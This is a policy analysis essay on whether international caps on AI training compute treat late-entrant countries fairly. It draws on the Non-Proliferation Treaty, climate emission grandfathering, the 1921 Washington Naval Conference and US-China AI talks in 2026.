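A state can complain on behalf of its citizens, who share the risks of AI and may come to depend on foreign companies for technology used in their hospitals, schools and armies. A firm barred from building a product has a weaker complaint, because governments often keep companies out of a market for safety reasons. Its potential customers have a better claim, because they pay more when incumbents face less competition.

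The best-known accusation made on behalf of firms is that incumbents exaggerate AI's dangers to win rules that protect them. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta also had a commercial interest in the argument, because it was then publishing its models' parameters.

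A low cap on new training would stop the largest developers first and let small ones continue, so the charge that it is unfair to latecomers doesn't hold. The charge is more plausible against the requirements for training runs below the cap. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP costs about half a million dollars in rented chips, and the review required by the MIRI draft would add to that. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over many runs, while a start-up may have only one.

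The charge of unfairness is strongest when a cap exempts existing models. No rival could lawfully launch a larger model, so the incumbents' products would become more valuable. Similarly, environmental rules that apply only to new plants give companies a reason to keep old ones running longer. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of such policies, found that favouring existing users also removes their incentive to clean up before regulation arrives. Under such a cap, an AI developer that had held back out of caution would own fewer protected models than one that had raced ahead.

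### What other governments have asked for

Governments outside the United States have said more about access to AI than about limits on training it. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which applies most directly to American export controls. Setting the same cap for every country is compatible with that position, but a cap that left those controls in place between countries in the agreement would be hard to reconcile with it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors.

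Developing countries also want a say in the rules. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and only seven had joined all of them. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The next month the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. These positions don't determine how the same governments would vote on a training cap, but an agreement run by two countries would clearly conflict with them.

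The 2009 climate talks in Copenhagen show how much resistance unequal terms can provoke, even when the richer side makes the larger sacrifice. *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011) describes a draft by Denmark and other developed countries that leaked during the talks. Under the draft, developed countries would have cut their emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050. Developing countries calculated, though the figure was disputed, that people in rich countries would still have emitted about twice as much each as people in poor ones. They objected to that ratio and to new limits on emerging economies.

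### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the closest legal precedent for an agreement that sets different rules for those who already have a technology and those who don't. It lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring any. In return, Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

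Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT's. The table compares the NPT with their draft and with the treaty proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023).

| | NPT | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leaders already have | The five keep their weapons but must negotiate on disarmament | Every state must ban possession and use above the cap | Everyone may go on using old models |
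| New building | Forbidden to all but the five | Forbidden to all above the cap | Forbidden to all above the cap, apart from exemptions |
| Sharing the benefits | A right to peaceful nuclear technology | A promise to work on distributing benefits globally | A preamble that seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits |
| Who can change the rules | A majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the nuclear agency's board | A future international agency, with yearly conferences of all members | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

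Both AI drafts are fairer than the NPT in how they treat the building of new systems, because the NPT never stopped its five recognized nuclear-weapon states from making more warheads. An AI agreement that copied the NPT would let the United States and China keep training above the cap while forbidding everyone else to do so.

The NPT's record gives late entrants reason to distrust promises without deadlines. The treaty has 191 parties and, as Scher and colleagues note, most people credit it with keeping down the number of nuclear states. But more than half a century after it took effect, all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. Partly out of frustration with this, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India, which regards the NPT as discriminatory, never joined it and later built its own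 weapons.

Miotti's Article IX repeats much of the NPT's disarmament article, including good-faith negotiations on ending an arms race, but leaves out disarmament itself. His treaty hardly needs a disarmament clause, because it already bans possession. The MIRI draft would need one, because it lets the leaders keep their models. Its preamble refers to preserving access to AI, which matters most to countries that already have it, while the NPT's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members.

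Refusing to join would also have worse consequences than under the NPT. India could stay outside that treaty and still run nuclear reactors, though it lost access to much foreign technology. Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and non-members are to be denied them. They justify this by arguing that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. If they are right, the world can't tolerate states that stay out. But a state that signs because it has no realistic way to refuse has not really accepted the terms, so its signature is little evidence that they are fair.

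Two other differences make it easier to correct unfairness in an AI agreement. First, a company can serve customers in any country with a model that stays in its own data centre, whereas a nuclear power can't give its neighbours the use of a warhead without spreading the danger. Second, the unfairness depends on the level of the cap. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a dangerous technology before it arrives, and a ban of that kind has no privileged owners. A cap above the frontier would be similar when states sign it, since nobody would own a model that others may not build, although the leaders would be much closer to the limit.

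### What the debate on emission rights adds

Climate negotiators have faced the related question of whether countries that polluted more in the past should get larger rights to pollute in the future. *What is grandfathering?* (Knight 2012) takes a definition from the philosopher Simon Caney, in which a fully grandfathered scheme bases each country's share of emissions on its past share and gives out those rights for free.

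Real schemes have been milder. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, Iceland could emit 110% of its 1990 level and Australia 108%, while most rich countries had to cut to 92%. Poor members had no such limits. Knight calls this moderate grandfathering because past emissions strengthen a country's claim but other reasons can outweigh them. Setting limits by past emissions alone would be indefensible, since it would deny poor countries the development required to meet basic needs.

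Every proposed training cap sets the same limit for all countries, so it is not grandfathering in this sense. A compute quota based on past use might allow each country to train with 1% of the compute in its largest earlier run. On the estimates used earlier, the United States could then train with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while a country whose largest run took 10^23 FLOP could use only 10^21.

Emission rights have to be divided among countries because each tonne emitted uses up part of what the world can safely emit. One developer's run at 10^24 FLOP may add a little risk, but it doesn't reduce what other developers are allowed to train, so nobody has to ration runs.

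Chips are different, because two countries can't use the same chip. If an agreement limited the total number of AI chips and divided them according to present holdings, the United States would get roughly three-quarters. Dividing them by population would give the United States about 4%, and India and China about 17% or 18% each. The MIRI draft sets no such quota in its articles on training and chips, but the veto it gives the two leading countries over chip transfers could have much the same effect.

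The rule on old models comes much closer to Caney's definition. Past training gives a developer something that others may no longer acquire, and the developer pays nothing for it. Philosophers have discussed three defences of giving polluters such rights.

The first argument is that the biggest polluters won't sign otherwise. Caney and other critics accept that a bad deal can be better than none. Bovens compares such concessions to bargaining with the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath without being fair. Knight similarly argues that paying protection money may be permissible but doesn't make the demand legitimate. The objection applies to the strongest closed models, whose owners could withdraw them, but not to open-weight models, which nobody could recall.

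Bovens offers a second, more ambitious defence, based on John Locke's theory of property. Settlers may fence off unused land as long as they leave enough of the same quality for others. When land runs short, no one may claim more, but the settlers keep their farms even if some are larger than others. Bovens argues that early industry likewise acquired some claim to the atmosphere, though considerations such as equality can limit it.

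In one way this argument works better for AI than for emissions. Training GPT-4 didn't stop anyone else from training a model of the same size, whereas emissions went far beyond what the atmosphere could safely absorb. But once a cap takes effect, late entrants can no longer get anything as good. Knight understands Bovens to hold that the condition of leaving others something as good must still be met after the first claims are made. On that reading, a cap that blocks late entrants weakens the leaders' right to keep their models for themselves.

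What the leaders knew also matters. Bovens distinguishes taking too much from being to blame for it, since early industrialists didn't know they were changing the climate. AI developers can't say they were unaware of the risks. According to Scher and colleagues, in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

The third defence, and the strongest, concerns the harm of giving something up. Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, imagines two equally rich countries, one emitting 10 tonnes and the other 5, that must cut their combined emissions to 10. Under an equal split, the first country would cut 5 tonnes and the second none. Knight thinks a split of 6 and 4 would probably do less harm, because people in the first country have built their lives around high emissions. A poor third country might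 still deserve a larger share than either.

Some of those costs may deserve no sympathy. Knight discusses an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which Louis deliberately acquires an expensive taste and then needs more money to be as happy as before. Few people think others should pay for Louis's taste. Knight answers that people didn't choose many of the habits behind high emissions in this way, since they formed them in childhood or before they understood climate change.

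Applied to AI, this argument supports protecting the users of old models more than their owners. Millions of people and many businesses rely on these models and would lose a great deal without them. Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), in *Individual Expectations and Climate Justice*, propose that such expectations are reasonable if people describe the present correctly and have no good reason to expect it to change radically. Users' expectation that they can keep using existing models meets this test reasonably well. Developers' expectation that they will be free to train ever larger models meets it less easily, because researchers have publicly called for a halt since 2023. An expectation of protection from competitors has no basis in the present.

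The emissions debate therefore supports keeping most old models in use, but it gives their owners little claim to exclusive control or to all the extra profit.

### The reply that everyone becomes safer

Supporters of a cap can answer that late entrants gain the most from it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list included models above 10^25 FLOP from developers in only four countries, so a cap would not stop anything most governments were doing. Their citizens would still be among the victims if a superintelligence escaped control. Without an agreement, a few companies in one or two countries impose that risk on billions of people who have no say in it, which is also unfair to the countries outside the race.

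This is a good reason for late entrants to want a cap, but it doesn't justify every term the leaders might attach. A cap without an American veto over chip shipments to India would protect Indians just as well from future training runs, provided inspectors could still track the chips. The reply is also less persuasive to governments that think the danger is remote or expect better AI to save many lives in poor countries.

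A cap also wouldn't protect late entrants from existing models. If OpenAI's rating is right, the United States would keep a model that can attack well-protected critical systems, and no other country could lawfully train one as large. For a government worried about American or Chinese hackers, the agreement would prolong that advantage.

### Shared access, payment and joint projects

Shared access is the remedy that follows most directly from the emissions debate, because it lets countries use a model without owning it. Companies already sell access abroad, but the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 showed that one government can cut off that access. An agreement could bar governments from cutting off members except for stated safety reasons, and let an international body review those reasons.

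Giving late entrants copies of closed models would be more secure for them, but it would spread dangerous abilities, and the state that shared a copy could never take it back. Sharing copies makes more sense for older models that experts already consider safe. The MIRI draft would let countries adapt such models, within a limit on further training. For a model the size of Falcon 180B, the limit would be about 93 billion tokens of new text, as calculated earlier, which is probably more than exists online in most of the world's languages. A country could use this to improve a model's command of a neglected language, but it couldn't train a large successor.

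Incumbents could also pay for their protected position. In the earlier illustration, a model that would earn $2 billion without a treaty earned $6 billion with one. The treaty creates the extra $4 billion, so a charge on that part would leave the company no worse off than without the treaty. Taking half of the extra from each of ten such models would raise $20 billion for developing countries. But nobody can observe what a model would have earned without the treaty. A simpler method would be for states to auction licences to keep running the strongest closed models, much as the European Union sells emissions permits. The EU gave away at least 95% of permits at first, then at least 90%, and firms had to buy a small but growing share.

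Miotti's Article VII is a single sentence committing states to cooperate in good faith on effective measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It names no amount, deadline or body to do the work, so a state could do almost nothing for years without clearly breaking it. A specific amount makes failure easier to see. In the Copenhagen climate accord, rich countries set a goal of $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. They met it two years late, and everyone could see that they had missed the deadline.

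Scholefield and colleagues think benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising ways to attract states to an agreement. Trade can work as a reward or a threat. In one plan they review, states would restrict trade in AI products with any country that an international body had not certified as meeting its standards. This might bring in more members, but mainly by penalizing states that refuse, so it would not make the terms fairer. The review also does not cover global inequality, because the safety proposals it examines weren't designed to address it.

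A joint laboratory would give late entrants a share in future AI development. Miotti and Akash Wasil have proposed an international consortium that alone could develop models above 10^24 FLOP. In principle, no country would then be ahead of another in new training. But the leaders would supply most of the chips and researchers, so they might control the laboratory, and its host country could seize it. The laboratory would also create the very models that the cap is meant to prevent. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no exemption for an international institute. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Until the restrictions are lifted, the laboratory could work on safety below the cap, which would give late entrants training and experience.

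### Higher limits and rollback

International agreements often give poorer countries more time or looser limits. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years. This worked because the damage depended on the total amount released, and those countries used little. Superintelligence is different because a single system is enough to cause the harm. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, it is equally dangerous wherever it happens, so a higher limit for late entrants would defeat the purpose of the cap.

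A narrower exception might be safe. If anyone can already download a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, another country adds little danger by training one of the same size with the same methods. The exemptions in the draft by Scher and colleagues could cover such a run. The country would gain trained researchers and its own model, but no capability it couldn't already download.

Rollback would remove the leaders' advantage most directly, and it parallels the disarmament that the NPT promises. But it would also hurt late entrants, whose people and companies use the same models, especially if they had no good alternative. This kind of equality benefits a country only by relieving it of a threat. Fairness is therefore a reason to restrict models that threaten other countries, such as those with strong cyberattack skills, but not to withdraw ordinary ones.

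### Votes in the governing body

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It can invite other states to its debates, but they can't vote unless they join the council. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the NPT's Board of Governors, by which they presumably mean the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. That board has 35 members, and none of them has a veto. The two council members would also pay the agreement's whole regular budget. Poorer states would not have to pay for inspections, but the inspectors would depend for funding on the two most powerful governments they inspect.

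Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can respond quickly, and speed is a serious concern. If every council member must approve a lower cap, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, it would pass 81% of the time with two members, 59% with five and 21% with fifteen. More vetoes would make it harder to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

However, states can have votes without having vetoes. A larger council could lower the cap by majority vote, while raising it would also require American and Chinese consent. Other decisions, such as how quickly inspectors must answer an application, who receives chips and what access to old models costs, affect late entrants most and have less to do with emergencies. A broader board could make those decisions by majority vote, and safety inspectors could object only on technical grounds.

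Whether the United States and China would accept this depends on what others can offer them. Scher and colleagues expect states to bargain over council seats according to their relative advantages, and they take no position on who should get one. Some latecomers to training models were early makers of the equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, has even more. But under the draft's commentary, Taiwan would follow the rules without signing, as it does with the NPT, so it would be bound by the agreement without a formal vote on it.

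## Whether negotiators would settle on the status quo

Governments would set a cap by bargaining. They would disagree about the danger and have different amounts to lose, and nobody could prove that one number was right. Bargainers in that position often settle on an option that stands out, such as a round number, an existing rule or the status quo.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this habit in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked a group to try to write down the same positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. These answers work only because each person expects the others to think of them too. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

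Negotiators can talk to each other, but Schelling argued that they face a similar problem. Suppose the United States prefers any cap between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP to no treaty, and China prefers any cap between 10^24 and 10^27. Both would then prefer any cap from 10^25 to 10^27 to failure. Each side concedes only as much as it thinks it must, and a side that has already moved from one arbitrary number to another can't easily convince its rival that it will go no further. A conspicuous number gives both a place to stop. Schelling's example is a car salesman who calculates a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 and so practically begs the customer to knock off the $7.63. A negotiator whose experts had calculated a best cap of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would be in much the same position.

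Negotiators are more likely to settle on a focal point when evidence is weak. Estimates of where danger begins differ by many powers of ten, so experts on each side could defend very different caps, and no study could show that 8 × 10^24 was better than 10^25. Existing proposals fit this pattern. Miotti, Aguirre, Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* all chose whole powers of ten. Tolga Bilge's ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 is an exception, but it is just above GPT-4's estimated training compute. Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap, but their reasons don't single out 10^24, and they accept that negotiators may change it.

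### The numbers that stand out

The table lists the most likely candidates. The last column compares them with the best cap in the earlier illustrative example. That cap is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the evidence from existing models is included and evaluators are assumed to miss a danger one time in five.

| Candidate | Why it stands out | Relative to the largest 2026 runs (about 1.3 × 10^27) | Relative to the best cap in the example |
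|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Round, and the cap in the strictest drafts | 1/1,300 | 1/8 |
| 10^25 | Round, and in EU law | 1/130 | Slightly above |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, the yardstick of the 2023 open letter | 1/65 | 2.5 times |
| 10^26 | Round, and in California and New York law | 1/13 | 13 times |
| 10^27 | Round, and close to the largest runs | About three-quarters | 125 times |
| 1.3 × 10^27 | The largest runs themselves | Equal | About 160 times |
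| 10^28 | The next round number above the frontier | 8 times | 1,250 times |

Those distances depend on the assumptions. If evaluators rarely miss a danger, the best cap in the example rises to the frontier, so the status quo would be the right choice. If the possible loss is much larger, the best cap is far below every candidate.

Rounding the cap to the nearest power of ten does little harm, because the result is never more than about 3.2 times away from the number that experts would choose. That gap equals roughly a year of algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate. But negotiators who choose the wrong power of ten, because a law mentions it or because developers have already reached it, can set the cap a hundred times too high.

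A cap at the size of the largest existing run would appeal to governments because no company would have to give anything up when they signed. Anyone who wanted a lower cap would have to explain why models that millions of people already use are too large. Figures already in law have a different advantage, since lawyers have defined them, developers already estimate their runs against them, and nobody can change them by training a bigger model. But legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26 as the levels where duties begin, and a company that accepts paperwork at 10^26 may oppose a ban at that level.

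Schelling also noticed that "none" is easier to agree on than "some". In the Second World War, armies kept poison gas off the battlefield without a negotiated bargain. He thought a rule allowing a little gas would have been much harder to maintain, because the two sides would have had to agree how much, where and against whom. For AI, the equivalent is a ban on all new frontier training, which would not require negotiators to agree on a number. The "hardwired" pause is roughly such a ban.

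At the end of 2026, 10^27 is both a round number and close to the compute used in the largest training runs, so it would be the strongest candidate for a cap if states signed now. After two years of fivefold annual growth, the largest runs would use about 3 × 10^28, and a cap of 10^27 would limit runs to about 3% of that.

### The Washington Naval Conference

Naval negotiators faced a similar choice in 1921. The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build expensive battleships, and peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had produced only resolutions about limiting arms. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November with a finished plan. *Disarmament*, a newspaper telegram of the time, reported that delegates had expected a formality.

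In a speech published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Hughes proposed that the three powers abandon their programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap some older ones, and build no more for at least ten years. Each power's existing strength would determine how large a fleet it could keep. He argued that one nation is as free to compete as another, and each can find grounds for what it does. If delegates had started from what each country needed, every navy could have made a case for more ships, but they could count the ships already afloat or under construction.

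Hughes measured strength by the tonnage of capital ships, as American naval experts advised, and counted unfinished ships according to how complete they were. *The Naval Ratio*, a press report from 19 November, traces the proposed ratio of 5:5:3 for America, Britain and Japan to this method. According to The Spectator (1921), the three countries would scrap or abandon 66 ships and keep 50, of which 22 would be British, 18 American and 10 Japanese. Britain and America could each have up to about 500,000 tons and Japan about 300,000, and no replacement ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

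The United States offered the most conspicuous sacrifice by proposing to scrap 15 ships still under construction, some of them 60% to 80% complete. According to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, America wanted to "antedate" the building holiday, so that work already begun would stop too.

Japan objected to the ratio and wanted 10:10:7, because its naval planners thought it needed a fleet at least 70% as large as America's to defend itself. It also objected to losing the *Mutsu*, the battleship in the deadline dispute described earlier. The navy had commissioned the ship on 24 October, 19 days before Hughes spoke. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), quoting the historian George Herring, says schoolchildren's donations had helped to pay for it, so scrapping it would have been painful at home.

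Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the powers adjusted the totals to preserve the ratio. According to an official statement printed in *Smaller Navies*, the United States would finish two battleships that were about 90% complete and scrap two older ones, the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. It would still have 18 ships, as originally planned, but they would total about 526,000 tons instead of 501,000. Britain had only one capital ship designed after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the *Hood*, so it won the right to build two more.

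Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for another agreement to keep the status quo, in which the United States and Britain promised not to change the fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. American codebreakers had read the telegrams that allowed Japan's delegates to give way, so Hughes knew he could hold out. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), a critical account, treated the fuss over the ratio as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's larger strategic plan.

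France had the best reason to complain about the reference date, because it had built little during the First World War. Hughes acknowledged that the war had distorted French and Italian strength and postponed setting their limits. France asked for 350,000 tons and had to accept 175,000, the same as Italy. It then refused strict limits on smaller vessels, and the treaty did not cap the number of cruisers.

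At the Washington Naval Conference, the powers based each navy's share on the status quo, which let them agree on a total well below what they had or were building. A cap on training compute gives every country the same limit, so there are no shares to fix. If the limit is below the frontier, the country with the largest training runs gives up the most, and a promise to preserve its relative position can't reassure it unless its old models stay in use. The naval cuts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that states would accept a cap far below today's runs.

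### Which date counts

Negotiators have to choose a date for the status quo, and they fight over which one to use. The Kyoto Protocol measured its limits against emissions in 1990. By the time states agreed on it in 1997, American emissions had risen by about a tenth, so the required 7% cut meant a cut of about 15% from the 1997 level. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third as its economy collapsed, but its limit was its 1990 level, so it had a large surplus of emission rights to sell. Several other former communist countries, including Poland and Hungary, obtained earlier baselines, from years when their factories produced more.

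Moving a climate baseline by a few years changed a country's limit by tens of per cent, but at current growth rates, moving the reference date for training compute by one year changes the cap about fivefold.

The status quo is also much harder to establish. Hughes could list battleships by name, but only the developers know how much compute their largest runs took. A company might overstate its largest run to get everyone a higher cap, or understate it to hide a capability from rivals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including the chips, hours and models involved. They intend the logs for checking a slowdown in capabilities research, but the logs could also show the largest run on a given day. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would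 be accurate enough for a cap, but the logs couldn't show the largest run on a date before companies began keeping them.

### Raising the status quo during the talks

Suppose two states, A and B, plan to set the cap at the largest run that either has completed by the day they sign. While they talk, each can hold its runs at their present size or raise them. When the cap takes effect, the state with the larger model gains 5 and its rival loses 5. A state that raises its runs pays 1, and each state loses 3 if the cap is higher, because a higher cap allows training closer to the point of danger. These values are invented. Each cell of the table gives A's result and then B's.

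| | B holds | B raises |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −8, +1 |
| A raises | +1, −8 | −4, −4 |

State A does better by raising, whatever State B does. It gets +1 instead of 0 if B holds, and −4 instead of −8 if B raises. B faces the same payoffs, so talks meant to limit training lead both states to make their runs larger, and each gets −4 instead of the 0 it would get if both held.

If the states feared the danger more, so that the higher cap lowered each one's payoff by 5 instead of 3, a state that raised while its rival held would get −1, so it would rather hold too. But if it expected its rival to raise, it would still do better by raising, since the cap would go up anyway. Both would hold only if each could trust or inspect the other, so even limited monitoring of large sites during the talks could help a good deal.

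The real contest is less even than the one in the table. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, so for now American companies are the most likely to raise the record. If talks lasted 17 months and the largest training run grew tenfold in that time, while China's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a 100-day run at the cap would need about 20% of that stock, up from about 7.5%. This gives China a reason to want an early reference date and the United States a reason to want a late one.

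**An early date.** If the treaty counts only runs completed before talks began and requires owners to withdraw anything larger, a state that raises wastes the cost of the run. It gains only if the talks collapse and it keeps its lead. With p as the chance of success, raising pays when

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (5 − 1) > 0

which holds for any p below 80%. States would need to be very confident of a treaty before an early date restrained them.

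Officials could keep the reference month unknown until the day of signature by drawing it by lot that day from the months since talks began. If a new run has a 50% chance of counting, raising gains nothing on average against a rival that holds, but it beats holding by 1.5 points against a rival that raises. The lottery would also reward haste, because runs finished early in the talks would be more likely to count. Drawing the month from before the talks would fix that, but would need the same withdrawals as any early date. Letting one government pick the date in secret would be worse, since that government could tell its own companies.

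Hughes got some of the benefit of secrecy by surprise, because nobody could build a battleship between hearing his plan and answering it. AI developers, however, have been hearing proposals for a cap since 2023, and a training run on chips they already own takes only months.

If the parties fixed the cap at 10^26 in the first draft, no training run could change it. They would avoid the game in the table, but after two years of fivefold growth the largest runs would be more than 300 times larger than the cap, and the companies that owned them would press for a new one.

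The temporary limit on record-breaking runs, described earlier, would make the choice of date matter less, but the two governments would have to accept some inspection before they had a treaty.

### The bargaining position in late 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but no one has announced talks about limits on training. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the White House's name doesn't mean that the two sides have agreed to discuss a ban on superintelligence.

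The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release and keeping people in command. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest result, as Bessent described it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, was that a person should always be involved in major military operations. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

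At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Dario Amodei favours coordination with China but concedes that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, expects the US and Chinese governments not to limit how capable AI becomes. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, he considers incident reporting the most feasible step, followed by shared testing methods and identity checks for users of the most dangerous models. Shared testing could produce an agreed threshold for cyberattack skills, so the first number the two governments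 agree on may be a test score.

No official of either government seems to have publicly proposed a FLOP figure for an international cap. The nearest thing is an argument about an American law, in which both sides use powers of ten. On 30 November David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked a proposal to start safety duties at 10^25 FLOP. He said that threshold was about a hundred times below the frontier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* identifies him as co-chair of the president's science advisory council and reports his claim that Anthropic is lobbying for the figure.

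Members of Congress who want a ban haven't chosen a number either. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed outlawing superintelligence. Their bill defines it by what a system can do (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026) and would commit the United States to seek international agreements (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Democrats won November's midterm elections, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions.

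The companies' promises don't include a limit. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They commit only to meeting regularly to set standards. Altman has suggested using those meetings to discuss limits based on perplexity, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

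Some companies have also slowed down on their own. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay, Amodei called this a long time in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. At fivefold growth a year, a six-week delay by every developer would make the largest run only about 17% smaller. A delay by one company might not affect the size of the largest run at all, because a competitor could train it instead. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it now cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

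If the dialogue ever turns to training, officials will probably begin with 10^25 or 10^26, which they already know, and use those figures to decide which models the two sides must test or report. A ban at either level would require Washington to stop its companies from doing training runs as large as those they have already completed, and nothing it has agreed to in 2026 is nearly that restrictive. A ban that both governments could sign soon would more likely start at the size of the largest runs at the time, or at the next power of ten above it.
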